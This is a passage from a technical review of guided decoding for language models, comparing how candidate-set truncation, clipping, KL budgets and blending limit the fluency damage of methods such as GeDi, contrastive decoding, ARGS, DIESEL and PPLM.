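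Ignoring the division by length, GeDi's exponent of 30 would multiply the weight of "good" relative to "of" by about 340 billion. The τ rule would also keep "good" in the candidate set, while "of" would stay only if the ρ condition kept it.

Zhong and colleagues measured how far strong guidance moves the candidate tokens away from the base model's. They used a Bayes-rule posterior like GeDi's, but with their own guides and without GeDi's filter. At each step, they compared the 200 most likely tokens under each of the base model, the guide and the guided distribution. Under strong guidance, only about 1% of the guided distribution's top 200 appeared in both other lists. The program then drew more and more tokens that suited the attribute but were unlikely under the base model, and fluency fell. GeDi's filter can't correct this drift because it ranks tokens by the same posterior that causes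 it.

*Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) describes CAIF sampling, which restricts candidate tokens in the opposite way. It runs a classifier only on the base model's most likely tokens, at most 100 in the experiments, then reweights them and applies top-k sampling. The paper justifies this restriction mainly by speed, on the grounds that some tokens are too improbable to be chosen even with a high classifier score.

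Whether that is true depends on the guidance weight. At a weight of 30, a token with a base probability of one in a million and a posterior of 0.99 scores almost 900 times as high as a token with a base probability of 90% and a posterior of 0.5. When guidance is this strong, cutting tokens by base probability changes which tokens can score highest, so it protects fluency as well as saving time.

A developer could combine the two filters by first removing the tokens the base model considers unlikely, then applying GeDi's filter to the rest. The ρ condition would then apply only to plausible tokens, and the τ rule could no longer admit unlikely ones.

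### Texts that stopped in mid-sentence

When Krause and colleagues used GeDi to make text less toxic, some samples ended in the middle of a sentence. A language model ends a text by generating a special end-of-text token, which is a candidate at every step. A detoxifying guide probably scores this token highly because a text that has ended can't become toxic later. Removing tokens with low base probability would usually prevent the problem, since the end-of-text token is very unlikely in mid-sentence, but GeDi's filter keeps the token if its posterior is high.

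Krause and colleagues dealt with this by adding a class bias of 2 and raising τ from 0.8 to 0.97. The two changes make sense together if the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of the non-toxic class. A posterior of 0.8 then becomes 0.967, so the new τ admits almost the same tokens as the old one. The weighting becomes weaker, because the bias pushes all the posteriors towards one, where the exponent has less effect.

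For example, suppose that ending the text has a posterior of 0.9, the natural next word has 0.5, and the base model gives the word 9,000 times the probability of the ending. Without the bias, the guide multiplies the odds of the ending over the word by 45 million, and the text stops. With the bias, the posteriors become 0.985 and 0.881, and the factor falls to about 29, so the sentence continues. If there are no other likely candidates, the word has far more than 80% of the weighted probability, so the filter can't remove it.

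The fix for damaged text was thus to weaken the guidance considerably, although ω stayed at 30. The value of ω alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly GeDi steers, since the same exponent can have a very different effect once a bias has shifted the posteriors.

### Greedy decoding and the human ratings

GeDi's published settings also use greedy decoding, which makes the method less sensitive to the tail. In the five-token example, sampling would choose "love" about once in 37 attempts, while greedy decoding would never choose it. The small probabilities of thousands of tail tokens also can't add up to a risk under greedy decoding, because a token is chosen only if it scores higher than every other candidate.

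Greedy decoding can produce repetitive loops, as Holtzman and colleagues observed. Krause and colleagues countered these with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This kind of penalty usually divides a positive logit by 1.2, so a logit of 12 would fall to 10 and the token would become about seven times less likely relative to the others.

With these safeguards, GeDi did well in a human evaluation of detoxification. Krause and colleagues generated 100 samples per model from prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Raters scored toxicity from 1 to 3 and linguistic quality from 1 to 4.

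| Model | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unguided | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GPT2-XL, first GeDi guide | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GPT2-XL, second GeDi guide | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Both guides reduced toxicity without lowering the average quality rating. The first guide's improvement in quality, from 3.23 to 3.44, is less certain. Salesforce describes it as bordering on statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the second guide produced almost no gain. In one of Salesforce's samples, unguided GPT-2 would have continued "You should just kill" with "yourself", but the guided model wrote "this one" and went on to discuss spreadsheets and college football. The passage rambles, though its sentences are mostly grammatical.

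These ratings are good evidence for the complete system but little evidence about the filter itself, because the guided and unguided models also differed in the weighting and the bias. Detoxification is also a fairly easy test, because nearly every plausible word is harmless at most positions. The posteriors there are high, so the base model's probabilities largely determine the next word.

Controlling sentiment or topic requires more from the guide. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran GeDi with its default settings. Classifiers detected the wanted sentiment in 91% of its texts and the wanted topic in 84%. These rates were among the highest in the study, but GeDi ranked near the bottom for fluency. Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi with top-k sampling (k = 200) instead of greedy decoding, and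 used the smaller GPT-2 Medium as the base model. Their raters gave its sentiment-controlled texts 2.60 out of 5 for fluency, the lowest score of the eight systems compared.

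## What does a restricted candidate set guarantee?

Keeping only tokens that are likely under the base model limits the damage guidance can do at any single step, however large the guidance weight. The limit depends on the least likely token in the set, so it varies a lot between top-k, nucleus and relative-threshold sets. None of these rules usefully limits the damage over a long text or stops the text from repeating itself.

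### As the guidance weight grows

Take two tokens, a and b, from the candidate set S. Under the guidance formula, the ratio of their probabilities is

q(a) / q(b) = ( p(a) / p(b) ) · exp( w · (r(a) − r(b)) )

If a has the higher reward, the ratio grows without limit as w increases, even if the base model strongly prefers b. All the probability therefore moves to the token with the highest reward in S. Tokens that tie for the highest reward share it in proportion to their base probabilities. Otherwise, the base model's probabilities affect only which tokens are in S.

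Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.98 and its tenth token 0.0002. With a top-10 set, the tenth token overtakes the first once the guidance weight w times the difference in their rewards exceeds log(0.98 / 0.0002), or about 8.5. At a weight of 10, a difference of 0.85 would be enough, which is possible in RAD because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. A nucleus at p = 0.9 or a relative threshold of 0.1 would leave only the first token, so no weight could change the choice.

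Strong guidance makes the worst token in the candidate set important. In ordinary sampling, that token does little harm because the program rarely draws it. Under strong guidance, the program picks it whenever the guide scores it highest.

### Two bounds on the KL divergence

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R, and write P(S) for the base model's total probability on the candidate set. The program removes the other tokens, divides the remaining probabilities by P(S), and applies guidance:

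q(v) = ( p(v) / P(S) ) · exp(w · r(v)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(w · r(v)) over the rescaled base distribution. Dividing by p(v) and taking logarithms gives

log( q(v) / p(v) ) = w · r(v) + log( 1 / P(S) ) − log Z

No reward is negative, so Z is at least 1 and subtracting its logarithm can only lower the right-hand side. No reward exceeds R either. The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over q, so

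KL(q‖p) ≤ w · R + log( 1 / P(S) )

The first term is the most that guidance can add, and the second is the cost of the cut.

Another bound follows from the fact that no probability exceeds 1. Since q(v) ≤ 1, log( q(v) / p(v) ) is at most log( 1 / p(v) ), and therefore

KL(q‖p) ≤ log( 1 / smallest p(v) in S )

This holds for every guide and every weight w, including under greedy decoding. Guidance approaches the bound when the least likely candidate has the highest reward and w is very large.

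In the top-10 example with R = 1, the first bound is about 2 nats at w = 2. The second is 8.5 nats at any weight, so it is tighter once w exceeds about 8.5. With mild guidance and bounded rewards, the first bound gives some protection even without a cut, since P(S) is then 1 and the divergence can't exceed w · R. But logit differences, such as those in DExperts, have no fixed upper limit, so only the candidate set provides a firm bound for guides that use them.

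### Comparing the three rules

To show how the rules differ, we can compare the confident step from the earlier example with an invented open step, where many tokens are plausible. In the open step, 20 tokens have a probability of 2% each, 100 have 0.4% each, 500 have 0.03% each, and the remaining 5% is spread over the tail.

| Step | Rule | Tokens kept | Least likely token kept | Ratio of most to least likely | Largest possible KL (nats) |
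|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Top-10 | 10 | 0.02% | 4,900 | 8.5 |
| Confident | Nucleus, 0.9 | 1 | 98% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Confident | Relative threshold, 0.1 | 1 | 98% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Open | Top-10 | 10 | 2% | 1 | 3.9 |
| Open | Nucleus, 0.9 | 454 | 0.03% | 67 | 8.1 |
| Open | Relative threshold, 0.1 | 120 | 0.4% | 5 | 5.5 |

Like any fixed k, top-10 keeps too many tokens at the confident step, where a wrong word is easiest to notice, and too few at the open step, where it drops ten tokens exactly as likely as the ten it keeps. The nucleus is loosest at the open step, where some of its 454 tokens are far less likely than the top ones.

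The KL values at the open step are large partly because the distribution there is widely spread, so choosing any single token departs far from it. Even a token with 2% probability gives a KL of 3.9 nats. The ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely candidates better indicates the risk to fluency, and only the relative threshold limits it directly. With a threshold of 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed 10, so a higher-reward candidate always outscores a lower-reward one once w times its reward advantage exceeds log 10, or about 2.3.

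The nucleus guarantees that at least 90% of the probability is kept, so truncation alone adds at most log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, of KL divergence from the original distribution. Top-k fixes only the number of candidates. That number matters under strong guidance, because a larger set is more likely to include a token that the guide scores far too high. If this happens to one token in 200 at random, the chance that the set contains at least one such token is 5% with ten candidates, 45% with 120, and 90% with 454.

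Experience with unguided sampling is a poor basis for choosing between these rules. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that most such rules keep the top part of the same sorted list. At any step, one rule's set therefore contains the other's, and the two sampling distributions differ by

1 − (smaller P(S) / larger P(S))

At the confident step, the nucleus and top-10 differ by at most 2% on this measure. Their result doesn't cover contrastive or reordering methods because a guide, for example, can move nearly all the probability to tokens that only the larger set contains. Two rules that are almost interchangeable without guidance may then produce different tokens every time.

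### Why unlikely tokens are suspect

These rules protect fluency only if a low base probability is a sign of a bad token. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why it often is. In training, a language model incurs a loss of −log p(v) when the next token is v, and this loss becomes enormous if the model had given v almost no probability. The model therefore hedges by giving every token a little. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

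model = λ · true distribution + (1 − λ) · smoothing distribution

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform, and λ is close to 1. Truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of tokens that can really occur.

The mixture limits how much probability an impossible token can receive. If smoothing accounts for at most 20% of the model's distribution and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, such a token gets at most about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million. A token with a probability of 4% must then be possible, yet a nucleus at p = 0.95 can discard it if more likely tokens already total 95%. For example, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so this nucleus excludes every other surname.

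The same work shows how one bad token can spoil the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues smoothed a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, with a uniform distribution. Once the smoothed model sampled a word to which the original model gave zero probability, its text turned to nonsense, because the new sequence had never occurred in training and the model could predict only from the uniform distribution. Neural models generalise better, but a guide that promotes a tail token may likewise leave the base model with a context it can't continue sensibly.

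Finlayson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture. Suppose the model never gives any token less than 99% of its true probability. The tokens that can really occur then hold at least 99% of the model's probability between them, which leaves at most 1% for an impossible token. Discarding everything with a probability of 1% or less removes every impossible token. In general, if the model underestimates log-probabilities by at most δ, a threshold of

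1 − exp(−δ)

is high enough.

This property is especially useful for guided decoding, where any token in the set might be chosen, but its condition is hard to meet in practice. If the model sometimes halves a token's true probability, the threshold would have to be 50%. With a threshold of 0.0009, which Hewitt and colleagues use as an illustration, the guarantee holds only if the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than about 0.09%. Even then, the guarantee is only that each token in the set is possible, and a possible token may still be a poor choice.

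Finlayson and colleagues also note that no threshold can correct a model that ranks a bad token above a good one. A model's internal state has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so the model can't represent every distribution and makes predictable errors. Their alternative uses the model's output matrix to identify some tokens whose true probability can't be zero, even though the predicted one is low. It can therefore keep an unlikely token while rejecting a likelier one. In pilot studies of unguided text, it did better than threshold methods when sampling was close to greedy.

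### Contrastive decoding with and without its constraint

The relative threshold comes from a method in which guidance fails badly without it. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) score each token by

log p_large(v) − log p_small(v)

In contrastive decoding, a large model is the base model and a small one from the same family is the guide. Small models are more prone to repeating themselves and drifting off topic, so subtracting their log-probabilities should discourage both. The method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the large model's top token, a rule that Li and colleagues call the adaptive plausibility constraint.

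The constraint prevents two kinds of error. The first is choosing an implausible token. At one step, the large model gives the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model gives it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so the token gets the highest score in the vocabulary. The threshold removes it. The second error is missing an easy choice. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the token that completes "unicorn", so the difference between them is almost zero and worse continuations score higher. The threshold leaves only the correct token, which is then chosen whatever its score.

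Li and colleagues removed the constraint to measure its effect, using GPT-2 XL as the large model:

| Measure | With constraint | Without constraint |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (similarity to human text, up to 1) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coherence with the prompt | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | 17.77 | about 200,000 |
| Diversity | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The perfect diversity score is another sign of failure, since random tokens rarely repeat. This is strong evidence that some guides need a restricted set. The evidence is weaker for ARGS or RAD at a modest weight, where bounded rewards and the base model's scores keep most tail tokens unlikely.

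Later methods use the same rule. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts the model's predictions under a positive and a negative prompt, includes it to prevent gibberish. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tests a range of thresholds when steering Llama 3.1 8B towards its system prompt. *Mixture of Decoding* (2025) sets the threshold at 0.5, which leaves at most two tokens at any step where the most likely token has a probability above 50%. In some experiments, *CONCOR* (2026) applies the threshold first and a further top-p and top-k cut after the contrast.

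The constraint can also produce gains that researchers credit to guidance. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' image captions mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. With Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was 31.2% for plain sampling and 28.8% for a contrastive method with the 0.1 threshold. It fell to 23.5% when they kept the threshold and removed the contrast, and to 22.8% with greedy decoding. The threshold had made sampling more like greedy decoding, and the contrast had made the captions worse. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already argued that the constraint turns sampling into a mostly greedy search. A fair test of a guide must therefore compare it with unguided sampling from the same candidate set.

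### From one step to a long text

The KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that guided decoding produces, so even a small bound per step soon becomes loose. Restricting sampling to a 0.9 nucleus adds at most 0.105 nats per token, but over 200 tokens this can reach 21 nats. Some texts would then be about 1.4 billion times as likely as under the base model, before any guidance is applied.

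A large total doesn't prove that the text is bad. Khanbayov and Kurban had Qwen3-1.7B solve school mathematics problems without guidance under two rules, a relative threshold of 0.05 and a nucleus at p = 0.95. Both rules used the same random draws wherever possible. The outputs differed on 73% of attempts within 256 tokens and on about 94% within 1,024, but the differences in accuracy were tiny across eight pairs of settings. The total is better understood as a sign that limiting each step doesn't guarantee fluency across the whole text. Guidance can choose a slightly odd but acceptable word many times in a row, and a rule that examines one step at a time won't detect the drift.

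Which tokens the rules keep also depends on the text so far, including any effects of earlier guidance. Since repetition makes a word more likely, a word that has already repeated stays in the set. A strict cut may leave nothing else, and then even a guide designed to penalise repetition can't stop it. Hewitt and colleagues tested how often repetition continues by taking the opening words of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeating the last three tokens five more times. With GPT-2 Large, 47% of continuations went on repeating under a nucleus, compared with 23% under a fixed probability threshold and 26% under one that depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability.

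Greedy decoding is the extreme case, with a candidate set of one token, which gives the smallest possible value for the second KL bound. Its text was repetitive in Li and colleagues' tests, with diversity scores between 0.01 and 0.08, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. Contrastive decoding avoided most of this repetition because of its guide. Its text became highly repetitive when they used the same model in both roles, and it also became repetitive when they made the small model's distribution almost uniform.

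### Thresholds that adapt to uncertainty

The relative threshold depends only on the probability of the top token. Some newer rules consider the whole distribution. Hewitt and colleagues' version, called η-sampling, discards tokens whose probability is below

min( ε, √ε · exp(−h) )

where h is the entropy in nats. With ε = 0.0009, the cutoff stays at 0.0009 until the step is more open than an even choice among 33 tokens, and then it falls. In a comparison of long unguided texts, people preferred η-sampling to a nucleus by 53% to 40%. The rule assumes that models make smaller errors at open steps, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption.

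Im, Ali and Gupta (2025) tested a similar idea with guidance in *Self-Aug*, a contrastive method for models that answer questions about images. They replaced the fixed relative threshold of 0.1 with

1 / (1 + exp(g · H))

where H is the entropy in bits and g is a positive constant. The threshold is 0.5 when the model is certain and approaches zero as uncertainty grows. If g were 1, it would be 0.27 at one bit of entropy and 0.05 at three bits. It would be stricter than the usual 0.1 below about 2.2 bits and looser above.

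On a test of visual perception with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the adaptive threshold raised the scores of all three contrastive methods they tried:

| Method | Fixed threshold of 0.1 | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 1,324 | 1,395 |
| VACoDe | 1,373 | 1,414 |
| Self-Aug | 1,345 | 1,431 |

It also did better than the opposite rule, which tightened the set as entropy rose. The result supports matching the size of the set to the model's uncertainty, but the test has short, fixed answers and provides no evidence about fluency in long texts. Part of the gain may come from the stricter cut at confident steps, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, as in Bendre and colleagues' experiments.

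An adaptive rule designed for sampling may be too loose for guidance. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that keeps ten tokens when the model is confident and more otherwise. Keeping ten is a cautious choice for collecting training samples, but with a strong guide, it would still admit the token with a probability of 0.0002 in the earlier example.

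### Tokens the guide needs but can't have

A token outside the set has zero probability at every guidance weight, even if the developer wants it. For example, a relative threshold of 0.1 excludes a word with a probability of 8% whenever the top word has more than 80%. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may prevent models from discussing topics or names that are already rare. The same risk applies to any style or subject that the developer wants but the base model seldom produces.

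Yang and Klein acknowledge the problem for FUDGE and measured it by varying how many candidates the classifier scores. Their measure of success at staying on topic was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the second doubling gained little. Perplexity was 48.9, 40.7 and 49.4 respectively, but it varied widely between samples, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger set harmed fluency. FUDGE's second cut, to ten tokens, may have limited the effect of enlarging the set.

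A guide that predicts the finished text can sometimes favor earlier words that make a needed word likely. In one of FUDGE's couplets, the line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too early, so FUDGE generated "pretty" first, and the line ended with "That's pretty clear." Guiding the choice of "pretty" changed the base model's predictions for the next word. This works only if the earlier words that lead to the goal are in the candidate set.

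The case for keeping several candidates is strongest in safety guidance. In *DIESEL*, Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) steer chatbots away from harmful topics by comparing each possible continuation with written descriptions of those topics. They chose top-k, with k = 5, partly because its fixed size makes the process predictable. They were also concerned about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. A successful jailbreak may give a harmful next token nearly all the probability. A nucleus would then contain only that token, leaving the guide no alternative at the step where the developer most wants to overrule the base model.

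This freedom carries a risk for fluency, which DIESEL's scoring formula increases. Each candidate's score is

p(v) + 15 · d · s(v)

where s(v) is its safety score and d is the difference between the highest and lowest safety scores in the set. If d is 0.26, the safest candidate gains just over 1 point on the least safe, enough to overcome any difference in probability. And because the formula adds the probability itself instead of its logarithm, a token with a probability of one in a million loses only 0.01 points to one with 1%. Within the set, very unlikely tokens get almost no penalty, so fluency depends heavily on the cut to five.

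Ganon and colleagues found that accuracy on three benchmarks of harmless questions barely changed, though those benchmarks don't measure fluency. They also varied k from 1 to 20 and found little effect on safety or accuracy. With k = 1, DIESEL has no alternatives to choose from, but it can still stop the response if the only candidate is too unsafe. The result suggests that most of the protection in that test came from stopping responses rather than choosing among candidates, which weakens the case for a larger set. SafeDecoding instead draws its candidates from tokens ranked highly by both the base model and a safety-trained version of it.

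## How is guidance clipped, rescaled or blended with the base model?

A candidate set restricts which tokens guidance can promote, while other safeguards limit how far it can promote them. A developer can cap or rescale the guide's scores, adjust the guidance weight at each step to stay close to the base model, or mix the guided probabilities with the unguided ones. Some of these measures have exactly the same effect as lowering the guidance weight.

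### What a guidance weight means

The same weight can be mild with one guide and extreme with another, because guides score tokens on different scales. RAD's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at a weight of 10, guidance can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. FUDGE's scores are log-probabilities, which can be arbitrarily negative, so they put no limit on how much guidance can change the odds at that weight.

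The rewards in ARGS have no upper or lower limit. Khanov and colleagues train the reward model on pairs of responses, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so their absolute level is arbitrary. A difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

The shape of the scale matters as well as its range. Suppose RAD and FUDGE make the same estimates of how well two tokens fit the wanted attribute. Guidance multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by these factors:

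| Estimates for the two tokens | RAD, weight 10 | FUDGE, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.0001 | 148 | 5,000 |

RAD's adjustment depends on the difference between the estimates and FUDGE's on their ratio, so FUDGE most heavily penalizes tokens whose estimates are close to zero. For log-probabilities, a weight of 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the base model's probability by the probability of the attribute once. Deng and Raffel point out that most methods of this kind follow Bayes' rule, but RAD has no equivalent natural weight.

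For the same reason, the weights in a method with several guides don't show which guide matters most. For example, the two guides that Kim and colleagues combine produce scores over different ranges.

The scale can change within one text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) points out that a reward model trained on complete responses could give every unfinished text a score of zero and still score the finished one correctly. Decoding would then be unguided until the last token, whatever the guidance weight.

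### Does ARGS add rewards to logits or probabilities?

The ARGS paper adds the reward to the model's "assigned output" for a token, but doesn't make clear what that output is. The scores in its illustration (0.75, 0.63, 0.51 and 0.07) look like probabilities, but they can't be probabilities from one distribution because they add up to 1.96.

The program in deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, the repository that accompanies the paper, takes the k largest logits and adds the weight times the reward model's raw output. It doesn't convert the logits to probabilities first, and it doesn't clip or normalise the rewards. Rashid and colleagues write the base model's term as a log-probability, which is equivalent because a token's logit and log-probability differ by the same constant for every token.

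Adding rewards to log-probabilities rather than to probabilities makes a difference to fluency. With log-probabilities and ARGS's weight of 1.5, a token a million times less likely than another needs a reward advantage of 9.2 to overtake it. With probabilities, an advantage of 0.67 would always be enough, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The code also shows how temperature can change the strength of guidance. In the sampled version, the program adds the weighted reward to the logit and then divides the total by the temperature, 0.7 by default, which raises the multiplier on the reward from 1.5 to about 2.1. If the program divided only the base model's logits by the temperature, the multiplier would stay at 1.5, so two systems with the same stated weight may apply different amounts of guidance.

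### Clipping the guide's scores

Clipping holds each token's guidance term, w · r(v), between −c and c. In the most extreme case, one token gets +c and another gets −c, so guidance changes the odds between them by at most

exp(c) / exp(−c) = exp(2c)

For c = 2, this limit is about 55. It holds for any weight and any error by the guide. It also keeps the KL divergence at each step at or below 1.67 nats, which guidance reaches when it raises a group of tokens from about 6% of the probability to 77%.

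In the earlier example with "She poured a cup of", the guide's mistaken score raised "umbrella" from 2% to 65%. The guidance terms were 0 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" and 5 for "umbrella". Clipping at 2 reduces the term for "umbrella" to 2 and its probability to 8%. "Coffee" still overtakes "tea", because its term is within the limit.

Clipping protects well against a few extreme scores but less well against many moderate errors. If the tail of unlikely tokens holds 5% of the probability, and the guide scores every tail token +2 and every plausible token −2, the tail's share rises to 74%. Removing the tail before applying guidance would prevent this.

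Clipping also has no distinct effect on a guide that adds the same bonus to every word on a list, since clipping a bonus of 8 to 4 is the same as using a bonus of 4. When the weight is large enough to push most scores past the limits, clipping discards the guide's ranking. Every token above the upper limit gets the same term, so the base model's probabilities determine the choice among them.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for rewards with an upper limit B. Over a response of T tokens, ARGS or a similar method stays within a KL divergence of

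T · B / β

from the base model, where 1/β is the guidance weight. This is the per-step limit from the previous section added up over the response. With a weight of 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows 256 nats over 128 tokens. If the guidance formula were applied once to whole responses, the limit would be 2 nats at any length. The difference arises because a token-level method can apply the full reward again at every step.

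The theorem gives a reason to bound rewards but doesn't show how doing so affects fluency. Khanov and colleagues varied the weight, the number of candidates and the models in their experiments but never capped the reward, so their results don't show this either. The case for clipping is therefore mainly arithmetic, although an experiment on copyright, described below, tested a similar limit.

### Centring and normalising

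Subtracting the average reward from every candidate's score has no effect on its own, but it matters if the scores are then clipped. ARGS responses had an average reward of 6.87 in Khanov and colleagues' main experiment. If all the candidates at some step scored between 5 and 8, a weight of 1.5 would give terms between 7.5 and 12. Clipping these at 2 would make them all equal and remove the guidance. Subtracting the average first would preserve the differences between candidates that score near it.

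Normalising also divides the centred scores by a measure of their spread, such as the standard deviation. This makes weights easier to compare between guides, but it turns noise into strong guidance at steps where the guide scores the candidates almost equally. For example, two candidates with rewards of 0.501 and 0.499 become +1 and −1, just as they would with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

DIESEL's scoring formula does the reverse, so guidance fades when all the candidates are about equally safe.

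A developer can also estimate a suitable weight from data. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) does this with texts whose correct next tokens are known. If p is the model's list of probabilities, e is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and δ is the list of guidance scores, the best strength for that token is approximately

μ = ⟨e − p, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖²

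The numerator measures how far guidance moves the logits in the right direction, and the denominator corrects for the size of the scores. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second is correct, and their guidance scores are −1, 2 and 0. Then μ is 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces μ to 0.04, so the guidance applied, μ times the scores, stays the same. The method combines these values of μ into one constant for each task, so it corrects the guide's overall scale but not its variation from step to step.

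### Setting the weight at each step

A fixed weight, as in the per-token objective of *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), keeps the penalty per unit of divergence from the base model constant, but the divergence can still be tiny at one step and large at the next.

A KL budget fixes the amount instead. The program looks for the weight at which the guided distribution is exactly k nats from the base model's. This is easy to find because the divergence never falls as w grows:

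d KL(q‖p) / dw = w · (variance of r under q)

The program can therefore try a weight, raise or lower it and repeat, without running either model again. In the "umbrella" example, guidance at w = 2 gives a KL divergence of 1.9 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats lowers the weight to about 0.74, which reduces the probability of "umbrella" from 65% to 10%. The budget limits the damage but doesn't remove the bad token, because KL divergence is an average over tokens.

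The budget should be a maximum, not a target. If the program had to use the whole budget when the candidates' rewards were almost equal, it would need a very large weight, which would amplify noise just as normalisation does.

The most complete test of such budgets comes from copyright protection. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a large "risky" model, which may have memorised protected books, with a small "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step they look for the distribution closest to the risky model's that is within k nats of the safe model's. The solution is

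p_safe(v)^(1−w) · p_risky(v)^w / Z

with w between 0 and 1. This is the guidance formula with the safe model as the base model and log(p_risky / p_safe) as the guide's score. If the risky model's own distribution is within the budget, w is 1. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the largest w that fits.

He and colleagues let unused budget accumulate. If the basic allowance is 0.5 nats per step and each of the first ten steps uses 0.1, the eleventh can use 4.5. They also reduce the budget at the start if the prompt looks memorised, since copying tends to begin early. They compared accumulation with a fixed cap at every step and with a single total that the program could use at any step until it ran out. Accumulation gave the best trade-off between reducing copying and maintaining text quality.

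With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, and at a setting that removed at least 75% of the measurable copying, the method scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, as rated by a language model. The safe model alone scored 3.0. Decoding was only about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone, because the safe model is small.

These results apply only partly to guided decoding. Here the guide produces more fluent text than the safe model, so departing from the safe model improves fluency. When the guide is a reward model, departures usually harm fluency, and saving unused budget for later steps becomes riskier. A step with 0.5 nats can't force any token below 61% probability, but a step with 4.5 nats can force one at 1.1%. A developer worried about fluency would probably also want to limit how much budget can be saved.

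He and colleagues also tested a stricter measure, the ∞-Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the safe model. Limiting this measure to k prevents any token from becoming more than e^k times as likely as it was under the safe model. This resembles clipping, but it restricts only increases in probability. Compared with the KL budget, this limit gave a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factual accuracy. This is some evidence that a worst-case limit works well for fluency, although the evidence is indirect because of the roles the models played.

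*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) uses KL divergence as a switch. At each token, it checks whether the divergence between a preference-trained model and its original version exceeds a threshold. This gave higher reward than the baseline at the same overall KL divergence, but KL divergence doesn't measure how well the text reads.

A cheaper approach sets the weight from the base model's confidence. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), which concerns models that run the same layers repeatedly, uses

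w = w_max · (1 − (p₁ − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If these are 98% and 1%, the weight is 3% of its maximum. If they are 35% and 30%, it is 95%. Guidance therefore almost disappears where one word is clearly right. The rule is less safe when exactly two words make sense. If each has a probability of 49%, guidance is at full strength even though every other token may be wrong, so the rule still needs a candidate set.

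### PPLM's two safeguards

Limiting guidance in these ways goes back at least to *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which describes PPLM, a method built on GPT-2. PPLM changes the base model's stored internal states, or hidden states, instead of adding scores to logits. For each token, it calculates which small changes to these states would make the wanted attribute more likely, and changes them in that direction 3 to 10 times. The base model then computes new logits from the altered states.

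Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without restraint, this quickly produces unrealistic text that satisfies the attribute model. They therefore added two safeguards:

1. A KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, pulls each change to the hidden states back towards the original next-token distribution.
2. Geometric blending combines the new probabilities with the original ones by multiplying (new)^γ by (original)^(1−γ) and rescaling. They set γ to 0.95 for sentiment, 0.8 for religion, and 0.9 for other topics and detoxification.

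The KL penalty and blending both seem weak in theory. In the objective behind the guidance formula, a KL coefficient of 0.01 would correspond to a guidance weight of 100. PPLM stops after a few small updates, so the size and number of these updates probably restrain it more than the penalty does. If the altered states make one token 1,000 times more likely relative to another, blending with γ = 0.9 reduces this factor only to about 500.

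The published ablation doesn't show how much either safeguard helps, because Dathathri and colleagues never removed them. They varied only whether PPLM altered the hidden states and whether it picked the best of several samples. With both safeguards on and one sample per prompt, human ratings changed as follows:

| Task | Attribute present, unguided | Attribute present, guided | Fluency, unguided | Fluency, guided |
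|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 11.1% | 46.9% | 3.60 | 3.39 |
| Sentiment | 19.3% | 39.6% | 3.54 | 2.79 |

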